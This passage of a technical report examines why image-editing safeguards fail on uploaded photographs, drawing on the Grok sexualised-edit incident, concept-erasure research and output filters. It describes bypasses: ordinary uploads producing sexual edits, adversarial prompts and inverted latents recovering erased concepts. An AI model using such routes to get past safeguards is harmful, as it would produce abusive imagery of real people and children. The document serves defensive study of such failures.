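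On this evidence, Grok had a weakly protected editing route. Whether its text route was any better protected remains unknown.

### What xAI could disclose

The safety training examples would be the most direct evidence. If they paired written requests with refusals and never included a photograph, the safety of Grok's image editing depended on that training transferring to uploaded images. If they included photographs of people, the training failed on a kind of input it had covered, which is a different problem. If xAI did little refusal training of either kind, there was little to transfer.

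It would also help to know how often, in the same weeks, Grok refused text requests for sexualised pictures of named public figures, and how often it refused requests for sexualised edits of those people's photographs. xAI could calculate both rates from its records of past requests, without generating any new pictures.

Even a large gap would not show which component was responsible. The Canadian findings describe Grok as a combination of specialised models, so a language model may have screened requests before an image model carried them out and separate filters checked the results. xAI would need to disclose which of these allowed the harmful edits, and how the image model behaved before any safety training.

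Some of this information may not exist in usable form. When the Canadian regulator asked for the number of harmful pictures of adults and minors, xAI replied that it had no reliable way to produce that number for the standalone service.

### Harmless uploads and late checks

The services tested in EditSafetyBench reacted most strongly to sexual uploads, but that would have done little to stop most of these edits, because the uploads were ordinary photographs and only the outputs were sexual.

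Matching pictures against known abuse material has the same limitation. AI Forensics notes that X compares pictures with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. A normal photograph of a child has no entry in such a database, and neither does a new picture made from it. According to Digital Trends' *Child abuse material continues to surface on X despite Elon Musk’s promises*, the Canadian Center for Child Protection identified 65 cases from before the restrictions in which Grok made sexualised or exploitative pictures involving children. Some of the children were known victims of abuse, and users had been able to submit photographs in which the children were clothed.

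A check on finished pictures could have caught many of these results before the account posted them. CNN's sources said X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted, and one questioned whether xAI was still using outside tools to detect abuse material. The sources are anonymous, but their claims are consistent with a system in which nobody reliably examined the output.

In November 2026, after Virginia and Oregon had sued, the company said that automated screening reviews every prompt before generation and every picture afterwards. The second check covers the stage at which these edits became harmful. The company didn't mention checking the photograph separately or together with the instruction, although "prompt" may include both. It again attributed the pictures to people who had deliberately worked around its safeguards.

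Regulators have mostly asked whether the companies should have foreseen the misuse. According to Mondaq's summary, the Canadian regulator concluded that the companies had not adequately anticipated it during development and that a different design could have substantially reduced the risk. Mondaq's *What The OPC’s Grok Decision Means For Your Organization* reports that xAI finished its privacy assessment of Grok Imagine only in March 2026, eight months after the launch. AI Forensics found that X's risk reports under European law named generative AI as a significant source of risk but did not mention Grok.

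None of these findings explains how the model was trained. By October, Ofcom had not decided whether X broke British law. Its investigation concerns the social network, and gaps in the law prevented it from investigating how the standalone service created illegal pictures. The two state lawsuits rest on claims that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards. These claims are still only allegations, though the lawsuits could make internal records public.

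### Other providers

The incident reports about other products don't pair a successful edit with a refusal of the same content in text, either.

During the surge, Bloomberg asked ChatGPT to edit a photograph to put a real person in sexualised clothing, and it declined. This shows that a widely used editor could recognise such a request. But this was a single test, and the instruction stated its purpose openly, so a safeguard that checked only the text prompt might have been enough.

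CNN also mentions videos of apparent minors in sexualised situations that researchers found on TikTok and on Sora, OpenAI's video app. CNN doesn't say whether their makers started from a photograph or a written prompt, so the videos are evidence that safeguards failed at other companies, but not that they failed on uploads.

Such cases are not necessarily rare. Journalists and regulators usually want to know whether a product will make a harmful picture, and once it has, they have little reason to repeat the request without the photograph. For commercial services, UniSAFE's matched requests are still the closest available comparison.

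## Training and filtering that take the input image into account

Developers can use pictures in the safety measures themselves instead of relying on text-based safety training to carry over to uploads. They can train the generator with example pictures, remove a concept during generation, or have the surrounding service check the upload and the result. Training with pictures doesn't by itself make a model safe on uploads. It also matters how developers use the pictures in training, what prompt they pair with them, and whether anyone then tested the model with a picture as input.

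### Pictures as examples of what to avoid

ESD identifies the unwanted concept by its name alone. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, add pictures to ESD in a method called Co-Erasing. The unedited model first generates up to 200 pictures of the concept from prompts such as "a photo of church". Each training step takes one of them at random, converts it into four vectors with IP-Adapter's encoder, and feeds these through separate attention layers, as IP-Adapter does with a reference image. If $v$ stands for the four vectors, the objective is

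$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(z_t, c, v) \;\to\; (1+\eta)\,\epsilon_{\text{old}}(z_t) - \eta\,\epsilon_{\text{old}}(z_t, c, v).$$

This is ESD's objective, but training uses a picture along with the concept's name. After training, the developer discards the image layers, so the finished model takes only text again.

A picture of a church may also contain trees, and training against the whole picture could damage the model's trees. Co-Erasing therefore refines the picture's vectors $Q$ using the word vectors $K$ of the concept's name:

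$$v = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)K.$$

The softmax produces weights that add up to 1, so each vector in $v$ is a weighted average of word vectors, and the picture only sets the weights. If the software follows this formula exactly, very little of the picture reaches the denoiser. That helps protect the trees, but it makes the training inputs more like text than like an upload or an ordinary IP-Adapter reference.

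| | ESD | AdvUnlearn | Co-Erasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 10.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Prompts with adversarial changes | 59.5 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Learned embeddings | 82.0 | 37.0 | 15.5 |
| FID | 22.1 | 18.4 | 21.3 |

*The first three rows give the percentage of cases in which the erased object returned. All figures are averages for parachutes, churches, French horns and garbage trucks, calculated from the results of Li and colleagues.*

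Co-Erasing did far better than ESD on learned embeddings, the closest thing to an image input in these tests. But AdvUnlearn, which trains against adversarially altered text and uses no pictures, achieved about two-thirds of that improvement. Li and colleagues report no tests in which a user uploads a picture to edit or supplies a reference image.

In their tests on nudity, using a wider range of words also greatly reduced the success of adversarial prompts. With one word, ESD let 76.1 percent of these prompts succeed. Adding unrefined pictures reduced the success rate to 32.6 percent but raised FID from 17.3 to 23.0. Using ten words and no pictures reduced the success rate to 29.7 percent, with an FID of 17.8. The full method, with refined pictures, reached 17.0 percent and an FID of 18.8. Li and colleagues argue that the benefit of extra words soon levels off, although the last three words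 still lowered the success rate by 8.5 points.

The source of the training pictures also mattered. When the researchers used real photographs instead of generated ones, the rate was 33.9 percent and FID was 23.9. They conclude that a model's own pictures better represent what it has learned about a concept. This may be right for text prompts, but users mostly upload real photographs, and the study doesn't test whether training on generated pictures also works for those.

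Another team, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text Prompts*, developed TICoE, which varies both the words and the pictures. A language model writes related phrases, such as "gothic church" and "church tower", and each training step uses a random weighted average $e$ of their text vectors. The picture enters as a latent. TICoE encodes a generated picture, adds a random amount of noise, and then adds a correction from a small network that examines the latent at three sizes. With $z'$ for the result, the objective is

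$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(z', e) \;\to\; (1+\gamma)\,\epsilon_{\text{old}}(z') - \gamma\,\epsilon_{\text{old}}(z', e).$$

These latents resemble an uploaded photograph much more than ESD's do, because they come from the unedited model's pictures and always contain the concept. However, the text vector $e$ always describes the concept too, so the objective sets no target for a latent that shows a church when the prompt is "a watercolour painting".

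TICoE's main tests all use text prompts. In the most detailed one, which erases guns, adversarial prompts succeeded in 2 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for Co-Erasing and 20 percent for ESD. TICoE's rate rose to 38 percent without the bank of phrases and to 16 percent without the processing of images at several sizes. The phrase bank therefore seems to have contributed more than this part of the image training. But the results are erratic. Banks of 20 and 40 phrases gave rates of 12 and 20 percent, both well above the final version's 2 percent, so small differences between settings mean little.

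Li and colleagues also found a large drawback of Co-Erasing that did not show up in its FID scores. They tested whether models with guns or tench erased could still draw six things with similar shapes or settings, such as cameras and goldfish.

| Model | Camera, after erasing guns | Goldfish, after erasing tench | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.5 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| ESD | 68.3 | 75.9 | 81.1 |
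| UCE | 87.3 | 59.6 | 83.6 |
| Co-Erasing | 39.7 | 48.2 | 57.3 |
| TICoE | 92.1 | 96.3 | 95.7 |

*Preservation scores in percent. The averages are calculated from the scores in Li and colleagues.*

Co-Erasing's low scores suggest that training against pictures can suppress an object's shape along with the object. A competing team ran the comparison and chose the erased and related concepts, so an independent test would be useful. But the result is consistent with the earlier finding for SPM and ESD that FID on ordinary captions can miss severe damage to particular concepts.

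### Pictures as examples of what to produce

Co-Erasing and TICoE push the model away from a concept without specifying what it should draw instead. VisualErase, the October 2026 method from Xiang and colleagues, gives it a target picture. To erase Van Gogh's style, they made ten realistic versions of each of 100 pictures in that style, using ControlNet with outlines and depth maps to preserve the scene. To erase a celebrity, they replaced the face in 50 pictures and left every pixel outside the face region unchanged. For nudity, they added clothing to the people in 109 pictures.

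The model learns to predict the noise that leads from the original picture to the edited one, with the picture's description as the prompt and with an empty prompt. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prompt}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{empty}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

The last term uses the edited versions again, with noise added, and keeps the model's predictions close to the original model's because these pictures contain nothing that needs to change.

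Xiang and colleagues trained versions without some of these terms and then tried to recover Van Gogh's style from inverted latents, with no text.

| Training | Style recovered | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76 | 14.0 |
| With the picture's description | 66 | 16.0 |
| With an empty prompt | 2 | 25.3 |
| With both | 0 | 22.0 |
| With both, plus the retention term | 0 | 14.7 |

*Recovery in percent. Lower is better in both columns.*

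All the trained versions used the same pairs of pictures. Training lowered recovery by only 10 points when a description always accompanied the picture, but by 74 when the prompt was empty. Most of the benefit therefore came from examples in which the model had to remove the style without any text, not from adding pictures alone. TICoE's training always includes text about the concept, which is a reason to doubt that it would work on an upload with a neutral instruction. Its training target is different, however, so only a direct test could settle this.

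The choice of which weights to train also mattered. When the full loss was used to train only the cross-attention matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$, the ones that UCE edits, the style returned in 46 percent of cases. Training all the cross-attention weights reduced this to 2 percent. Training self-attention alone reduced it to zero, but 6 percent of adversarial text prompts still succeeded. Training both kinds of attention reduced both rates to zero. Each rate appears to rest on 50 cases, so the difference between zero and 2 percent is a single picture. The gap between 46 percent and the other rates is much too large to be chance. It supports the argument from the architecture that training only matrices that receive text protects poorly against image inputs, even when the training examples are pictures.

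VisualErase also reduced recovery of a celebrity's face from inverted latents from 100 to 6 percent. STEREO, which had stopped every text-based attack on the same face, still allowed 94 percent. For nudity, the result depends on the detector. Xiang and colleagues report zero recovery with their own evaluator, but the older detector NudeNet flagged 19.5 percent of cases, compared with 100 percent for the original model. Some of NudeNet's detections were clearly wrong, since it also flagged armour and puppets. Their evaluator is stricter. On the labelled examples used to set its thresholds, it had no false positives but missed 4 of the 19 positives. The true rate is probably low, but not necessarily zero.

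The researchers give no recovery rate for tench, because their classifier often labels other fish and fishing scenes as tench. The numerical evidence for VisualErase therefore covers one artist, one face and nudity, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Xiang and colleagues did not test VisualErase on image-to-image generation, inpainting or reference images. It should have a good chance of working in image-to-image generation, because its training inputs are noised pictures that contain the concept, which is also what SDEdit gives the denoiser. But training covers only the picture's own description and the empty prompt, and a user who uploads a Van Gogh painting might write "add a boat". Inpainting would be harder, since the software keeps restoring the unmasked part of the upload.

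The effect on other concepts is also uncertain. FID on 30,000 ordinary captions rose from 14.0 to 14.7, but the study reports no figures for other painters. Each training pair maps a painting to a realistic picture, so any harm would probably show up first in other painted styles, and a test on ordinary captions would mostly miss it. Erasing Van Gogh's style took 14 minutes of training on one graphics processor, about half as long as STEREO needed, not counting the time to prepare the pictures for either method.

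### Removing a concept during generation

A developer can also intervene during generation. *M-ErasureBench*, whose inverted latents defeated ESD, UCE and Receler, introduces IRECE, a countermeasure that adds a single operation to an erased model and needs no training.

Suppose generation starts from the inverted latent of an airliner photograph. The erased model removes noise as usual until it reaches a chosen step. IRECE then runs the half-finished latent through a denoiser with the word "airplane" and records how strongly each region attends to that word. It enlarges the attention maps from the different layers to a common size, adds them together, and marks every position where the total exceeds a threshold. If $M$ is 1 at the marked positions and 0 elsewhere, the new latent is

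$$x_t^* = (1-M)\odot x_t + M\odot\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is fresh random noise. The erased model then continues from $x_t^*$ and has to fill the marked region again, guided by the runway and sky around it.

IRECE intervenes early, at step 781 of 1,000, counting down. At that step, Stable Diffusion's noise schedule gives the picture a weight of about 0.21 and the noise a weight of 0.98, so a patch of pure noise is close to the input the denoiser would normally receive in that region. Later, such a patch would no longer match its surroundings. The developers found that intervening too late left blending errors and traces of the object, while intervening too early disrupted the whole picture.

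| Method | Latent from the erased model | Latent from the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.9 → 35.1 | 57.3 → 29.0 |
| UCE | 94.9 → 54.4 | 95.2 → 54.7 |
| Receler | 94.4 → 42.2 | 79.0 → 37.9 |

*CRR in percent without and with IRECE, for an empty prompt, from *M-ErasureBench*.*

These are large reductions, but between a third and just over half of the pictures in the first column still show the erased object. Results also varied widely between classes. With ESD and latents from the erased model, IRECE lowered the rate for trucks from 90.7 to 9.3 percent, but the rate for automobiles only from 98.0 to 62.7 percent. With UCE, the rate for automobiles after IRECE was still 82.0 percent. IRECE helped less when the prompt named the object, lowering ESD's average from 57.5 to 44.2 percent.

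We can't tell how much of the reduction depends on the earlier erasure, because *M-ErasureBench* doesn't apply IRECE to an unedited model. Replacing most of an airliner with noise might remove it from some pictures even without erasure. The lower rates for ESD suggest that erasure helps, since a model that has partly lost the ability to draw an object should be less likely to restore it. That would also fit ESD-u's advantage over UCE in finishing pictures that another model had started.

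IRECE needs the name of the concept in advance, and it may also need a second model. The paper's main description takes the attention maps from the unedited model, which a developer would have to keep running beside the erased one. The step-by-step algorithm instead takes them from the erased model when that model computed the latent. Those maps may be poor, especially with UCE, which changes how the word "airplane" matches regions of the picture.

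IRECE also suits some inputs better than others. A style isn't confined to one region, so the mask for a Van Gogh painting would cover almost all of it. An SDEdit upload that enters halfway through the schedule arrives after step 781, so IRECE would never act on it unless the developer moved the intervention to a later step. In inpainting, the software would restore any visible part of the airliner that IRECE had replaced. The published results include no control pictures without the erased object, so they don't show how often IRECE would damage an upload that should pass unchanged.

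### Judging the picture and the instruction together

A filter that checks only the uploaded image misses harmful edits of ordinary photographs, as in the Grok case, and can block harmless edits of sensitive ones.

Xiang and colleagues ran into the second problem while preparing their training pictures. In September 2026, they asked a GPT-based image service to replace the face in a photograph of a celebrity so that the person was no longer identifiable. The service blocked the result. When they described the purpose more explicitly, it blocked the request for involving a public figure. These are only two attempts, but they resemble the risk-reducing edits that Gemini and GPT Image blocked in EditSafetyBench.

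Newer image filters, often called guardrails, can apply different rules to the same picture. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trains a model to judge a picture against a policy written in ordinary language. In the second of two training stages, the model explains its reasoning and gives a verdict, and is rewarded when the verdict matches the correct label for that policy. A museum could then allow nude paintings that a children's service would block, without either training a new filter.

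*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests this ability with 2,000 cases built from only 265 pictures, so each picture appears with between seven and eight policies on average. A filter that always gives the same verdict on a picture can't do well. The paper also trains a guardrail on matched pairs in which one policy blocks a picture and another allows it, with an extra loss term that separates the two verdicts. The paper reports that existing guardrails and general vision-language models often fail when the policy changes, and that its own model does substantially better.

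Both guardrails receive a picture and a policy. An editing service would also have to give them the user's instruction and have them judge what the combination would produce. For example, if the policy forbade images of airliners on beaches, a photograph of an airliner would be acceptable with the instruction "brighten this photo" but not with "change the setting to a beach". The matched pairs in *PolicyShiftGuard* suggest training such a filter on examples that share a photograph and policy but differ in instruction, including pairs with opposite verdicts. EditSafetyBench could then test the filter, although the benchmark's labels would need to distinguish a harmful edit from a neutral edit of an already unsafe picture.

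Even a good filter that checks the input image and the instruction together has to predict the edit before it is made. "Make it more summery" might change the light, the scenery or a person's clothes. A strict filter would block many harmless requests like this, while a permissive one would leave the decision to a check on the finished picture.

### Checking the finished picture

An output filter examines only the generated image, so it works the same way whether the request was a text prompt, an upload, a mask or a sketch, and it doesn't have to be trained on each new kind of input. This is an advantage over safety measures inside the generator, whose effect depends on how the image was requested.

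Filtering doesn't remove the difference between text prompts and uploads, however. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model draws a forbidden airliner for 5 of 100 text prompts and leaves a forbidden airliner in place for 80 of 100 uploads. A filter that catches 90 percent of airliners reduces these rates to 0.5 and 8 per 100, so uploads are still 16 times as likely to produce a forbidden picture. The filter may also catch fewer airliners in edited photographs than in fully generated pictures if its developers trained it mostly on generated ones.

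Some harms aren't visible in the result. A picture of an adult in swimwear might be an advertisement the person posed for or an edit of a stranger's profile photograph, and the two could look alike. No check that only examines pictures can establish consent. A filter that compares the upload with the result could at least detect that a recognisable person now wears less than before. The service would then need a rule that doesn't depend on knowing who consented, such as refusing every edit of that kind. X announced a similar rule in January.

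An unsafe picture can be corrected instead of blocked. *SafeEditor* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes the prompt and the finished picture, writes an explanation of what is unsafe, and produces an edited version. It then checks that version and repeats the process until it finds nothing more to correct.

To train it, the researchers collected 27,253 prompts and had Stable Diffusion 3.5 generate a picture for each. GPT-4o judged each picture. If it found a problem, it rewrote the prompt slightly and Stable Diffusion generated a new picture, for up to four rounds. The "corrected" pictures in the training data are therefore new pictures from safer prompts. VisualErase's celebrity pairs, by contrast, differ only in the face, which would matter more to someone who wants their own photograph back with a single change.

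On two sets of harmful prompts given to Stable Diffusion 1.4, SafeEditor raised the share of safe pictures from 85.3 to 94.4 percent. PromptGuard, which changes the prompt's representation before generation, reached 96.9 percent, but its pictures matched the prompts much less closely. Its CLIP score, which measures that match, fell from 33.6 to 25.1, compared with 32.6 for SafeEditor.

SafeEditor's other main result is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent on the I2P prompts, compared with 16.9 percent for LLaVAGuard and 37.7 percent for ImageGuard, two output filters. But they count a SafeEditor case as rejected only if the picture is still unacceptable after three rounds of editing, so a harmless picture that SafeEditor changes unnecessarily and then accepts doesn't count as an error. A fairer comparison would count the safe pictures each system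 blocked or altered. SafeEditor may also share GPT-4o's mistakes, because GPT-4o supplied both the training judgements and the labels for this test.

All of SafeEditor's main tests use pictures generated from text prompts. It could process an edited upload in the same way, since it needs only a picture and a prompt. But covering an injury in a news photograph, unlike in an invented battle scene, would falsify a record of a real event, so a refusal might be better. SafeEditor also doesn't receive the original upload, so it can't distinguish an unsafe element added by the generator from one already in the user's photograph.

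### What developers report about uploads

Company documents give more detail about which safeguards exist than about how well they work on pictures. The statements below are the companies' own claims.

In February 2026, Black Forest Labs (2026) described a broader procedure than the filtering and adversarial training it had named for FLUX.1 Kontext. The company hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test whether text-to-image and image-to-image attacks could make its models produce child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images. Cinder tested early, intermediate and final versions, before, during and after fine-tuning. It also ran the same tests on leading open models from other companies. Black Forest Labs says the results informed its decision to release the models.

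This design covers text and uploads at several stages of training, so it could resolve most of the questions about transfer that outsiders can't. The comparison with other companies' models would also show whether a low rate was unusual. Readers would need the rates for each kind of attack at each stage to draw any conclusions.

Training matters particularly for Black Forest Labs because people can run some of its models outside any hosted service. Its *FLUX.2 dev* page offers the model's files for download and lists the model for image-to-image generation and editing.

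OpenAI relies more visibly on its service. Its April system card, *ChatGPT Images 2.0* (2026), states that the core safeguards share their foundations with those of Images 1.5, with additions for new risks. The September card for Images 2.5 says the same about 2.0. A weakness in how the shared foundations handle uploads could therefore persist through several versions, even as each version adds protections elsewhere.

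According to OpenAI, Images 2.5 keeps more of a picture's details when users change its setting, style or composition. This makes it a better editor for most users, but it could also leave a person more recognisable in an unwanted edit, as xAI's move to Grok Imagine did. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a card for Images 2.6 that covers safety evaluations and safeguards, and a separate card for a classifier of child sexual abuse images.

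OpenAI gives only an overall failure rate for Images 2.5, which can't replace a separate rate for uploads because it depends on the mix of requests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service fails on 1 percent of text prompts and 5 percent of uploads. If uploads make up a tenth of the test, the overall rate is 1.4 percent. If they make up half, it is 3 percent. A company could report a lower rate than a competitor, or than its own previous version, only because its test included a smaller share of uploads.
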